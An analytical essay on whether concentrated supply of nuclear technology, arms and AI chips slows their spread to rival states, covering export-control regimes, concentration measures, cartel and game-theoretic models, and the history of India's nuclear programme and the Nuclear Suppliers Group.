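# Supplier Concentration and the Spread of Nuclear, Military and AI Capabilities to Rival States

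## What are sensitive capabilities, and when is their supply concentrated?

Supplier concentration is the extent to which a few states or firms provide an input that others need. If only a handful of sellers can provide what a country needs to build a nuclear bomb, an armed drone or a powerful AI system, those sellers may be able to decide which countries get one. Governments have acted on that belief with nuclear technology for most of the period since 1945, and more recently with AI chips. How well the evidence supports this belief varies a good deal from one technology to another.

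A sensitive capability is one that governments do not want to spread, because a state that has it could seriously harm others. Export control officials tend to apply the word "sensitive" to the inputs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the common rules of a body that exporting states set up in 1975, call for restraint in selling any sensitive plant, equipment, technology or material that could contribute to a nuclear weapon. Buyers of enrichment or reprocessing plants must meet six conditions, the first of which is full compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. A supplier here is a state that can provide these inputs, or a firm that sells them under a state's export licence.

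Many sensitive inputs are also ordinary commercial goods, usually called "dual-use". The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* defines dual-use items as those with civilian applications as well as military, terrorist, mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, defines them as hardware, software and technology with both civil and military purposes. The European list of goods that need a licence includes nuclear materials, electronics and computers.

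Sales of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, are harder to refuse than sales of weapons. Militaries buy battle tanks, but most buyers of enrichment plants or processors have civilian purposes, so a supplier that refuses them all loses legitimate business. A buyer who wants to build a weapon can also give a civilian reason for the purchase, and that reason may be true.

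"Rival" can mean the supplier's own adversary, as the Soviet Union was to the United States and as China now is in AI chips. It can also mean any other state that gains the capability, including an ally. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) lists the threat to abandon an ally among the tools that great powers use against the spread of the bomb, which makes sense only if they also don't want allies to have one. Staying ahead of an adversary and limiting the number of capable states are different aims. From 1975, Washington and Moscow worked together to restrict what third countries could buy, even though they were each other's chief adversary. A government might also refuse chips to one adversary while selling them to twenty friendly states, which would protect its lead but let the capability spread.

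### The two routes to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons, which split other atoms. The two kinds that matter in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, revised 2024), a primer by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, calls the shortage of such material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

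Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, and it is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes are the same element and behave almost identically. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90 per cent or more, although a competent designer with enough material could make a weapon from anything above 20 per cent. One kilogram at 90 per cent contains as much uranium-235 as nearly 130 kilograms of natural uranium, and a real plant needs more than that because it never recovers all of it. Export control is difficult because a plant built to make reactor fuel can, after some rearrangement, make bomb material. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2025) includes this overlap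 among the basic facts of nuclear policy.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it remains in the spent fuel, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant must separate it out before it can be used in a weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that this is easier in principle than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated by ordinary chemical methods. The main difficulty is the radiation, which makes heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment necessary.

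A reactor alone therefore does not give a state a bomb. Its fresh fuel is normally too dilute, and the owner cannot extract the plutonium in its spent fuel without a reprocessing plant. Gheorghe uses this to explain why, under export rules, suppliers try to stop sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants but let reactor sales continue. A hedger is a state that has an enrichment or reprocessing plant and could make bomb material at short notice, but has not built a weapon.

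The rule may not hold for some newer reactor designs. TerraPower's Natrium reactor, planned for Wyoming, is one of several that would use uranium enriched well beyond the usual 5 per cent, though not past 20. The Union of Concerned Scientists, citing independent analysis, disputes the common view that this fuel could not be used directly in a weapon, and says these reactors would need enough of it to make nuclear weapons. If it is right, anyone who exports such a reactor with its fuel also exports bomb material.

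Reactor sales come with safeguards, which are inspections and accounting, mostly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors look for diversion, which means taking material out of peaceful activities to make a weapon or for unknown purposes, and for misuse, which means using a declared plant for undeclared activities. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, irradiates it to produce plutonium, and removes it. Safeguards can make detection more likely, but the state still has the plant.

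### Chips, compute and weights

An advanced AI model also depends on a few inputs that are hard to do without. Its chips are specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Compute is the processing capacity that thousands of these chips provide when they are connected and powered in a data centre. Developers use it first for training. The model makes a prediction about text or other data, and a program measures the error and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. This cycle repeats for weeks or months. When training ends, the weights are stored as a file.

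Running the model means loading that file on to chips again. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a service with millions of users needs a great deal in total. A state needs both the file and chips to run the model. If it has only the chips, it must either get hold of somebody else's model or train its own, which also requires data and experienced engineers.

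These inputs reach a buyer in different ways. A chip has to be shipped to a foreign buyer, unless the buyer rents time on it over a network. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, as open-weight models, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the model's answers. A competitor can still acquire part of the model's ability by training another model on those answers, a method called distillation.

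### Six ways to get there

Buying is only one way to acquire a capability. For nuclear weapons Gheorghe distinguishes six pathways:

- developing the materials and technology at home;
- developing them jointly with other countries;
- buying them from another country;
- obtaining them from smugglers;
- capturing the facilities of a defeated enemy;
- receiving help from international bodies that exist to promote civilian nuclear power, and that may assist a weapons programme without meaning to.

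Every state that built the bomb used more than one pathway. The United States ran its own programme and worked with Britain and Canada. The Soviet Union combined domestic work with German scientists, captured German facilities, centrifuge technology from Sweden, and spies inside the American project. The list does not treat espionage as a separate pathway. States have rarely captured anything useful, and the black market, though it helped Pakistan and North Korea, has never been as robust as the legal one. The common pathways are domestic development, joint development and trade. According to Gheorghe, trade contributed to some degree to eight of the ten programmes that produced a weapon, all except the American and the British.

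"In some degree" covers anything from a decisive purchase to a marginal one. But the list does show which routes concentrated supply could affect. It directly affects purchases. It has a less direct effect on joint development and smuggling, where the goods or knowledge still have to come from somebody who has them, and hardly any effect on what a country can make for itself.

### Monopolies, cartels and chokepoints

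A monopoly is a market with one seller. It is the clearest case of concentration, but according to Gheorghe it has hardly ever existed in nuclear trade. Most markets for sensitive goods are oligopolies, which have a few sellers that must each consider what the others will offer.

A suppliers' cartel here means a group that agrees on what its members will not sell and on what conditions they will sell the rest, unlike an ordinary cartel, which agrees to keep prices high. A great power that tries to hold all suppliers to such limits acts as a market regulator, or in Gheorghe's term a "thwarter". The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the leading example of a suppliers' cartel, though it is looser than the cartels in Gheorghe's theory, where one member's objection is enough to stop a sale. Changes to the group's guidelines require unanimity, but under those guidelines the seller of an enrichment or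 reprocessing plant "should consult" the other governments about the terms, which falls short of a veto.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that buyers cannot avoid and that one or very few suppliers control. Before a commercial plant can enrich uranium, for example, another plant has to convert it into uranium hexafluoride gas. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Market Competition in the Nuclear Industry* (2008), a study by an intergovernmental expert group, counted only three major suppliers of this service on the world market, plus a fourth that mainly sold it in a package with uranium and enrichment. Conversion made up only about 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear fuel, so a chokepoint need not be an expensive step. Such a chokepoint constrains a power company, which has no wish to build a conversion plant, but it constrains a determined government only until that government is able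 to build one.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. One takes each seller's share of the market as a percentage, squares it, and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 100², or 10,000, and a market of many very small firms comes close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when there are fewer sellers or when their shares become more unequal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), American competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

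Competition authorities use the index to judge whether a few firms have enough market power to overcharge. Using it to judge whether sellers can withhold a technology requires first deciding who counts as one seller. A firm that needs a government licence to export cannot make the sale if the government refuses, so Gheorghe counts exporting countries rather than the separate companies inside them. This choice changes the result a great deal, as the same four firms show.

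| How one counts the sellers | Shares (per cent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate firms | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| The two largest firms answer to one government | 70, 20, 10 | 5,400 |
| That government and the next form a cartel; the smallest seller stays out | 90, 10 | 8,200 |
| All sellers join the cartel | 100 | 10,000 |

Assigning a firm to a single government is not always easy. In 2008 the reactor builder Westinghouse was a mainly American company, but its majority owner was Japanese and a Kazakh uranium producer owned a tenth of it. More than one government may have a say over what such a firm exports.

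The third row of the table shows a worse problem, because an index of 8,200 suggests a near-monopoly even though a buyer refused by the cartel can still go to the seller outside it. If that seller's share fell to 1 per cent, the index would rise to 9,802, but the buyer's position would hardly change. Market shares matter to a power company because it needs a steady supply at a fair price, whereas a state that wants a bomb may need only one plant from one supplier that does not mind what the plant is for. Gheorghe notes that some suppliers stay out of cartels because the business is good, and that they are freer than members to offer the terms buyers want.

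Market shares also depend on what one measures. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calculated its figures for enrichment as a service, in which a customer pays to have uranium enriched and takes away fuel, whereas a would-be nuclear state wants the enrichment machines. If several companies competed hard for service contracts but none would sell a plant, an index of the service market would make the technology look easier to buy than it is. Market shares can also make the technology look harder to buy than it is, because they record only past sales and so leave out any country that has the technology but has not yet exported it.

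Because cost and price data for nuclear deals are rarely public, the agency's experts assessed competition using ten indicators rather than measuring it directly from transactions. These included market shares, barriers to entry, long-term contracts, alliances between suppliers and trade restrictions, and the experts admitted that judging them was partly subjective. Barriers to entry matter most for the spread of weapons, since they determine how long a market stays concentrated. In enrichment, these barriers are partly deliberate. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency observes that few countries have the technology, and that governments entrust it to few operators, because it is so sensitive. Concentration in enrichment is therefore partly a product of earlier efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it cannot simply be treated as the reason those efforts succeeded.

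## Why might fewer suppliers slow the spread?

A government that wants to buy an enrichment plant has to bargain for it, and its bargaining power depends on which other suppliers it could turn to. Gheorghe bases a theory of proliferation on this. She assumes that some governments want nuclear weapons, mainly for their security, and examines how the market helps or hinders them. She argues that competition among sellers makes sensitive technology easier to get, and that great powers can suppress this competition only under certain political conditions.

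### What competition gives the buyer

Buyers of nuclear technology can't afford everything on offer, so when one seller wins a contract, several others usually lose out. Gheorghe considers market share the main goal of nearly all sellers, ahead of profit. Each seller therefore fears that a rival will make a better offer, and the buyer can use that fear to start a bidding war. The buyer may not even have to approach a second seller, because the first knows who else could supply the goods and will make concessions to avoid losing the contract to them.

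When suppliers compete, a buyer can get a lower price, a better product or looser conditions of use. A lower price leaves the government more money for a military programme. A better product might be a larger reactor, which produces more electricity but also more spent fuel from which to extract plutonium. Conditions of use matter most for the spread of weapons. A seller that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to one that does not, and Gheorghe thinks a seller's willingness to overlook possible military use can decide who wins it.

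To show how a buyer's options multiply, she uses the formula for combinations:

C(n, r) = n! / (r! × (n − r)!)

Here n is the number of suppliers available to the buyer, r is the number that the buyer makes compete at one time, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. With ten suppliers and four competing at a time, C(10, 4) = 210, which Gheorghe describes as 210 possible bids.

The arithmetic is right, but 210 is the number of possible four-bidder contests, not a measure of how far the terms improve. Each supplier would appear in 84 of those contests, presumably with much the same offer each time. If a buyer invited all ten to bid at once, there would be only one possible line-up, since C(10, 10) = 1, yet that contest would be the most competitive. In the textbook model of price competition between identical products, two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost, so a second supplier may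 matter more than the next eight. Gheorghe acknowledges that a buyer may be able to play only a few suppliers against each other, and that one who approaches too many may run out of resources. Her argument can do without the formula because it depends only on the claim that a seller with rivals finds it harder to insist on conditions.

### What a cartel changes

A suppliers' cartel removes the buyer's leverage by holding all sellers to the same rules. If every member refuses to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, a buyer gains nothing by threatening to go to another member. The members still compete to sell reactors, ideally under "full-scope" safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, including those it built itself.

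Gheorghe ranks a cartel above great powers' other tools, such as sanctions, air strikes and threats to abandon an ally. She argues that these are all likely to fail if the target can still buy what it needs. After an air strike, for example, it can buy new equipment and put it somewhere harder to hit. She may underrate the other tools, because her theory takes the desire for a bomb as given, and sanctions can also work by changing a government's mind. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, give the buyers' wishes more weight. They agree that the superpowers had to collude to coerce some states, but argue that this was practical only because most states complied voluntarily.

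In Gheorghe's account, great powers organise the cartel because smaller states lack the economic and military means to restrain other countries' exports. A single great power is best placed to do this because it has no equal to coordinate with and can put pressure even on suppliers outside the cartel. Two great powers can each monitor the suppliers in their own stable bloc of allies, but if they are bitter rivals, each has reasons to undermine the other's controls. Several great powers have even more difficulty, because each is tempted to leave the burden to the others, any of them can block a decision that requires unanimity, and they must agree on a punishment before they can deter rule-breakers.

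Gheorghe derives five predictions from this reasoning:

| Great powers | Regulation of the market | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Several, in intense rivalry | Very weak | Sharp rise |
| Two, in intense rivalry | Weak | Steep growth |
| Several, in mild rivalry | Limited | Moderate rise |
| Two, in mild rivalry | Strong | Slowdown |
| One | Very strong | Levelling off |

The order of the rows implies that the intensity of rivalry matters more than the number of great powers, since several powers on tolerable terms are predicted to regulate the market better than two hostile ones. These predictions are not easy to test. A "sharp rise" and "steep growth" would look much alike in the data. A historian would also have to judge how intense a rivalry was without considering whether the rivals formed a cartel, or the argument would be circular. Gheorghe's historical test covers 1945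 to 2014, which includes no period with several great powers, so two of the five rows rest on theory alone.

If great powers cannot form a cartel, they may enter the market themselves. By selling reactors, a great power can influence which technologies a buyer gets and how it uses them, and better judge what the buyer intends. But this also adds another seller to the competition the great power would like to end.

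### Profit against security

In Gheorghe's theory, the sellers want market share and the great powers worry about nuclear proliferation. Economists who study the arms trade usually assume that the same government has both concerns. Levine, Sen and Smith's *The Economics of the International Arms Trade* models competing suppliers who profit from a sale but are also affected by what the recipient does afterwards. Levine and Smith's *The arms trade and arms control* (1995) combines a small number of such suppliers with many buyers, each worried about its regional rivals. The problem in these models is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal. If one exporter arms a dangerous state, every country that state might threaten bears the risk, while the exporter alone collects the money. Each exporter therefore sells more than the exporters as a group would want.

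An invented example shows how the number of suppliers and their attitudes interact. The price is 100 minus the total quantity on sale, and each unit costs 20 to make. Every unit sold, whoever sells it, does 30 of harm to each "concerned" supplier, while unconcerned suppliers ignore the harm. Each supplier chooses its own quantity, taking the others' quantities as given.

Let Q be the total sold and q one seller's share of it. The seller's profit is (80 − Q) × q. Selling a little more earns the margin of 80 − Q on each extra unit, but it also lowers the price of the q units that the seller was already selling. A concerned seller subtracts the 30 of harm as well, so it stops expanding when

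80 − Q − q − 30 = 0, which gives q = 50 − Q.

An unconcerned seller sells q = 80 − Q units, where Q is total sales. A concerned seller also subtracts the harm it suffers, 30 per unit, so two concerned competitors sell Q = 2 × (50 − Q), or 33.3 units in total. If the two form a cartel, they choose Q jointly and subtract the harm to both, 60 per unit, so they maximise (20 − Q) × Q and sell 10 units.

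| Suppliers | Total sold | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One concerned monopolist | 25 | 75 |
| Two concerned competitors | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Three concerned competitors | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| A cartel of two concerned suppliers | 10 | 90 |
| One concerned and one unconcerned competitor | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| The cartel of two, with an unconcerned seller outside it | 40 | 60 |

Among concerned suppliers, fewer sellers mean fewer sales. Each additional seller adds less to total sales than the one before, and the total stays below 50 however many sellers there are. The cartel sells less than the monopolist because it counts the harm to two countries, while the monopolist counts only the harm to its own.

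A change in attitude has a larger effect. If one of two concerned competitors stops caring, sales rise from 33.3 to 43.3, and it would take seven concerned competitors to sell more than that. The supplier that still cares sells only 6.7 of the 43.3 units, and the other makes most of the sales it gives up. The cartel fares even worse against an outsider. Its members do best to sell nothing, and the outsider sells 40 units. If the same three suppliers competed freely, they would sell 45, so the cartel now prevents only 5 units, compared with more than 23 when it had the market to itself.

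These results depend on the harm being large. When harm is below 16 per unit, adding a third concerned seller raises sales more than replacing one of the two with an unconcerned seller. The number of suppliers may therefore matter more than their attitudes for goods that worry exporters only slightly, but attitudes are likely to matter more for the technologies that governments most want to withhold.

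### When one sale is enough

In the example, each unit adds a little harm, which suits artillery shells better than enrichment plants. García-Alonso and Hartley (1999), in *Export Controls, Market Structure and International Coordination*, distinguish two ways for exporters to measure the total damage. They can add up everything they all sell, or they can count only the most capable item anyone sells, a rule economists call "best-shot". The best-shot rule fits powerful computers, because a country that needs one machine able to simulate a nuclear test can't replace it with many weaker ones. García-Alonso and Hartley point out that, in practice, export controls mostly limit quality rather than quantity.

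They then consider two governments, each with one firm that could export either a high-quality or a low-quality version of a product. Each government cares about its own firm's profit and about the highest quality that either firm exports. If the other government allows the high-quality version out, holding back achieves nothing for security and loses business. If the other government holds back, restraint does achieve something, and a government will choose it when its concern for security is greater than

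(profit as the only high-quality exporter − profit when both hold back) ÷ (high quality − low quality).

When both governments pass this threshold, it is stable for both to restrict exports or for neither to, because in each case neither government would gain by changing course alone. Both would rather restrict together, but they may not reach that outcome. Promises help little, because each government gains if the other holds back and so would promise restraint regardless of its own plans. If only one government cares about security, the only stable outcome is that neither restricts. Governments slightly below the threshold would still like both sides to hold back, but each would be tempted to cheat once the other had done so. They would need a penalty for cheating, and the multilateral export-control bodies had none when García-Alonso and Hartley wrote.

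More suppliers make agreement harder, because one country selling the high-quality version does as much damage as all of them selling it. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all of them do is 81 per cent for two suppliers, 59 per cent for five and 35 per cent for ten. This argument does not depend on prices, and it is probably more relevant than the price argument for nuclear technology, where a buyer may want only one plant.

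Some agreements address this problem. In 1993 the Australia Group, a body of states that controls exports related to chemical and biological weapons, adopted a "no-undercut" policy. A member that wants to make a sale another member has refused must first consult that member. Either the other member withdraws its refusal, or both refuse. García-Alonso and Hartley expect such rules to matter most where firms compete hard and have no captive customers. When each firm has customers its rivals can't take, a firm that holds back doesn't lose them to a rival, and promises of restraint are easier to believe. By 1999 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, had discussed a similar rule but not adopted it. Such a rule binds only members, so it doesn't restrain an unconcerned seller who never joined.

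García-Alonso and Hartley find one way in which restraint by leading exporters might spread to sellers whose governments don't care about security. Some exporters profit by selling poorer buyers cheaper versions whose quality is well below the leaders'. If the leaders agree to export less capable goods, these followers may lower their own quality to preserve the gap. This holds only if the leaders' new limit is still above what the followers can make. It also assumes that buyers choose mainly by income, but a buyer the leaders have refused on political grounds may be willing to pay a follower a great deal for its best product.

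A single seller might also earn money by not selling. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, analysed auctions in which a state suffers if a particular rival gets the weapon. When those losses are large enough, the seller does best to keep the weapon and collect payments from the states that feared its sale. This is close to extortion, but it gives a monopolist another reason for restraint. With two independent sellers, a threatened state that pays one is still exposed to the other. Levine and Smith's 1995 article examines a scheme in which a suppliers' cartel instead pays the buyers. The cartel taxes arms exports and distributes the proceeds to the recipients, which would give them some reason to accept controls.

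### When refusal creates new suppliers

All these calculations hold the number of suppliers fixed, but refusals and high prices can increase it by leading buyers to make the goods themselves. The cost of doing so limits how far any cartel can restrict the goods. Suppose that buyers in the invented example could make them for 70 a unit. They would still buy from two concerned competitors, who charge 66.7, but they would make their own rather than pay the cartel 90. Because they want 30 units at a price of 70, the total in use would be three times what the cartel intended. The cartel could stop them from making their own only by selling them those 30 units at just under 70. The goods would still spread, though the cartel would keep the revenue and perhaps some say over how buyers used them.

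In *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation*, Levine and Smith (2000) model such a buyer, which has to decide under uncertainty whether to make an irreversible investment. They found that controls can stabilise regional arms races, but can also increase the incentive to proliferate when buyers can develop their own production. A country that has built a factory during an embargo still has it when the embargo ends, and may then begin to export. If it built its industry in defiance of a cartel, it is not an obvious candidate to join that cartel. García-Alonso and Hartley mention Israel and South Africa as importers that developed their own defence industries. In *Arms Trade and Arms Races*, Garcia-Alonso and Levine (2007) conclude that regulating supply will not be enough to prevent proliferation among countries that start without an arms industry.

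The threat of refusal can also reduce concentration among producers. *Military Procurement, Industry Structure and Regional Conflict*, by Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, models governments as deciding through their military purchases how many domestic arms firms survive. Governments may favour these firms because they fear losing foreign supplies in a conflict. Concentration in the world industry therefore depends on how willing producing countries are to import from one another. It rose after the Cold War, when the five largest firms' share went from 22 per cent in 1990 to 42 per cent about a decade later. But a supplier that cuts off its customers gives other governments a reason to keep even an inefficient domestic firm alive.

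Export controls can benefit buyers as well as suppliers. Dunne and colleagues model buyers as pairs of regional rivals, in which each side's new weapons offset the other's. In the model, producing countries gain substantially if they cooperate, and limiting the technology they export shifts part of those gains to the buyers. A government might accept weaker weapons if its rival had to do the same, and it would then have less reason to build its own. This arrangement is harder to achieve when one rival has a supplier outside the agreement.

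The usual reply to the argument about home production is that producing at home is slow and may fail. Gheorghe grants that a domestic programme protects a state from outside interference, but it is costly and not necessarily the most efficient route to a bomb. A cartel can raise that cost by refusing components and training as well as complete plants. Refusal should therefore slow the spread where making a technology without help is much slower or more expensive than buying it, and should have little effect where the gap is small. Disagreements about refusal are often about the size of that gap. On chips, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites analysts who warn that Chinese firms' efforts to "design out" American technology could make controls less effective in the longer term. It also cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. Both could be right, since a buyer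 may start to replace foreign chips without the sellers' research suffering.

### Influence over a dependent buyer

A dominant supplier can also use its position without turning away any buyers. Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country gains power over trading partners that cannot easily replace it, because it can threaten to interrupt the trade. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) applies this idea to global networks, such as the one banks use to send payment messages. Many of these networks run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut other states off.

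A supplier's influence lasts only while the buyer needs it. Threatening to stop deliveries may win a concession, but it also gives the buyer a reason to look for another source, and a supplier that carries out the threat has less left to bargain with. How long the influence lasts depends on what the supplier sells. A state that supplies enriched uranium can withhold it each time the customer's reactor needs fuel, whereas a state that sells an enrichment plant loses most of its influence when the plant starts working. A dominant supplier may therefore do better to sell fuel rather than enrichment plants. A supplier that wants to deny a capability altogether can't rely on the buyer's dependence in the same way, because refusing to sell begins to end that dependence.

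### Is a monopoly the best case?

Having fewer suppliers may not always be safer. In the doctoral thesis *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, Choi (2012) argues that moderate competition produces the strictest conditions of sale. Under intense competition, suppliers compromise on safeguards to avoid losing the contract. A supplier with little competition may ignore the risk of proliferation, especially if the buyer is a minor customer. Under moderate competition, suppliers have reason to agree on common conditions, so that none has to make demands alone, and to stop one another from loosening those conditions to win business.

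Choi bases this on three cases from the 1960s and 1970s: sales to India under strong competition, to South Korea under moderate competition, and to North Korea by the Soviet Union alone. These cases do not isolate the effect of competition very well. Canada and the United States were the main suppliers to both India and South Korea, so "moderate" cannot refer only to the number of sellers. North Korea was also an unattractive market, which might by itself explain why it received little attention.

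Choi's point about vigilance still usefully corrects the economic models, which assume that a concerned supplier knows how much harm it does. In the invented example, a monopolist that failed to notice the harm would sell 40 units, more than three concerned competitors would. Competing exporters have a commercial motive to find out about each other's careless sales and complain, but a monopolist has no competitors to do this.

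Baker (1976), in *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, argued that a monopoly on nuclear technology was never an option, even for the United States. At the time, more countries were exporting the technology, some had begun to sell complete fuel-cycle facilities, and exporters were undercutting one another's safeguards. He thought a cartel could control the sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants and make it more expensive for a country to develop nuclear weapons independently. But he expected strong political objections to a cartel and saw some risk that it would lead countries to develop nuclear technology on their own. Exporting countries would also have to give up some of their economic interests to extend safeguards.

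## Did competition among nuclear suppliers help states build the bomb?

Nuclear exporters were already forming a cartel when Baker weighed the merits of one in 1976. Until then, they had sold reactors, and in some cases the means of extracting plutonium, under few common rules. Gheorghe tests her theory by comparing how many states built the bomb before and after exporters began to coordinate.

### Counting sellers and bombs

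Gheorghe set out to identify the supplier of every research reactor, power reactor, and enrichment or reprocessing plant in the world from 1939 to 2014. Her data cover 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She drew on sources in eight languages, documents from twenty archives and dozens of interviews. She counts a country as a supplier only if it sold a complete facility to another country. She leaves out countries that had the technology but never exported it, because some may not have wanted to export it. Her overall counts also omit components, materials and training.

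She then plots the numbers of suppliers, facilities sold, nuclear-armed states and candidates over time. Candidates are states that were seeking the bomb, were hedgers or were trying to become hedgers. She divides the years after 1945 into three periods according to relations between the great powers.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Years per new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 4.3 |
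| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 8 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 (and South Africa gave up its weapons) | 24 |

In the first period the number of suppliers grew steadily, and they sold enrichment and reprocessing plants with few restrictions. These sales fell steeply after 1975. Since 1990 exporters have mostly sold reactors, under safeguards. The last period began and ended with nine nuclear states, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea built its own after 1991.

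This is the pattern Gheorghe predicted, but it rests on only ten events. Suppose the ten arrivals had fallen at random over the seventy years. The chance that seven or more of them would fall in the first thirty is the sum of

C(10, k) × (3/7)ᵏ × (4/7)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

for k from 7 to 10, or about 8 per cent. The comparison that bears most directly on the cartel is between the two halves of the Cold War, which had nine arrivals in 46 years. There the chance of seven or more in the first thirty years is 34 per cent, so the drop from seven to two could easily be luck.

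Excluding the first three nuclear states weakens the comparison further. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949 and 1952, but Gheorghe dates the emergence of a nuclear market only to the early 1950s. Without those three, four states built the bomb between 1953 and 1974, or one every five and a half years, compared with one every eight years after the cartel began. One of the four, China, got most of its foreign help from the Soviet Union, which was then its ally rather than one of several competing suppliers.

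Counting only countries that have made a sale is also somewhat circular. When a buyer persuades a new country to sell, the number of suppliers and the number of sales both rise by one, so the two tend to move together whatever the cause. If demand disappeared, the count would include no new suppliers, even if every potential exporter were eager to sell.

The figures for candidates support the theory better. There were twelve candidates in 1975–80, so a loss of interest in the capability did not start the slowdown. Gheorghe thinks many of the twelve would have become nuclear states or hedgers if exporters had kept competing freely. To support this, she examines India, South Korea and Romania, whose efforts had different degrees of success and can be traced through newly declassified documents.

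### Atoms for Peace and the Indian bomb

At first the superpowers tried to keep nuclear technology to themselves. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted cooperation even with America's wartime partners, Britain and Canada. That year, American and Soviet leaders tried and failed to create a monopoly over nuclear trade under the United Nations. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew enough to build nuclear facilities and had few qualms about selling them. They expected the great powers to deal with the spread of weapons.

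Because the United States could not stop this trade, it joined in. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear assistance to states that agreed to forgo the bomb. The Soviet Union soon launched a similar programme. Gheorghe sees both as attempts to control the market by supplying it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the superpowers helped to establish in 1957, had little authority because some members, including the Soviet Union and its allies, refused to open their facilities to inspection.

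Atoms for Peace also enlarged the market it was supposed to control. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group based on British archives, the United States kept atomic technology classified and made no effort to commercialise it until Eisenhower's speech. It then declassified the information, and commercial exports gradually began.

India took advantage of the competition among suppliers. Homi Bhabha, the chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission, could deal with both sides in the Cold War, and India said it would consider help from any country that attached no political conditions. France signed a cooperation agreement with India in 1951 and proposed to build a research reactor. Indian officials told the other Western suppliers enough about these talks to keep them interested, and a British official worried that his country was "running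 a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain provided the designs for Apsara, India's first research reactor. The French deal would have put France in charge of five years of joint studies and construction. Britain gave India more control over the technology and, in Gheorghe's judgement, a better reactor.

Bhabha used the same approach with the superpowers. In July 1955, as the United States was arranging a research reactor near Bombay, he accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that he had reached an agreement in Moscow. After Soviet leaders visited India that November, the Soviet Union proposed nuclear cooperation, and Indian officials then told the Americans about the benefits it could provide. American firms later built India's first nuclear power stations, and India got better finance, technology and conditions of use from the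 United States than it would have got from the Soviet Union.

These episodes show that competition improved the terms India received. They show less clearly that it enabled India to build the bomb, because the plutonium for the 1974 test depended on other transfers. Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor in a deal completed in 1956, and the United States supplied its heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. An American firm, Vitro International, helped design the reprocessing plant at Trombay, where India first produced plutonium in 1964.

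Competition played some part in these transfers, since fear that India would turn to the Soviet Union spurred the Americans to act. But neither transfer looks much like the result of suppliers outbidding each other. The United States and Canada were partners in the CIRUS deal, which Canadian records treat as part of an aid commitment. The lack of rules was probably at least as important as the competition. According to Stewart, CIRUS came without safeguards partly because the parties agreed on the transfer before the International Atomic Energy Agency existed, and the reprocessing know-how apparently did not require an American export licence.

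India later refused international safeguards on its imported facilities and preferred separate arrangements with each supplier. In Gheorghe's account, the market gave the country the means to build a bomb, but India's interest in one came mainly from fears about its security after China's first nuclear test in 1964.

### How exporters formed a cartel

India's test on 18 May 1974 exposed a gap in the existing rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards on nuclear exports but did nothing to discourage the sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology. A committee under the Swiss academic Claude Zangger was compiling a "trigger list" of exports that would require safeguards, but like the treaty, it dealt only with equipment and materials. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty, did not take part. An earlier group of Western suppliers had met in the 1960s after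 India began looking for a power reactor. Stewart reports that this group had not produced a coordinated system either, and that France in particular insisted on deciding each sale on its merits.

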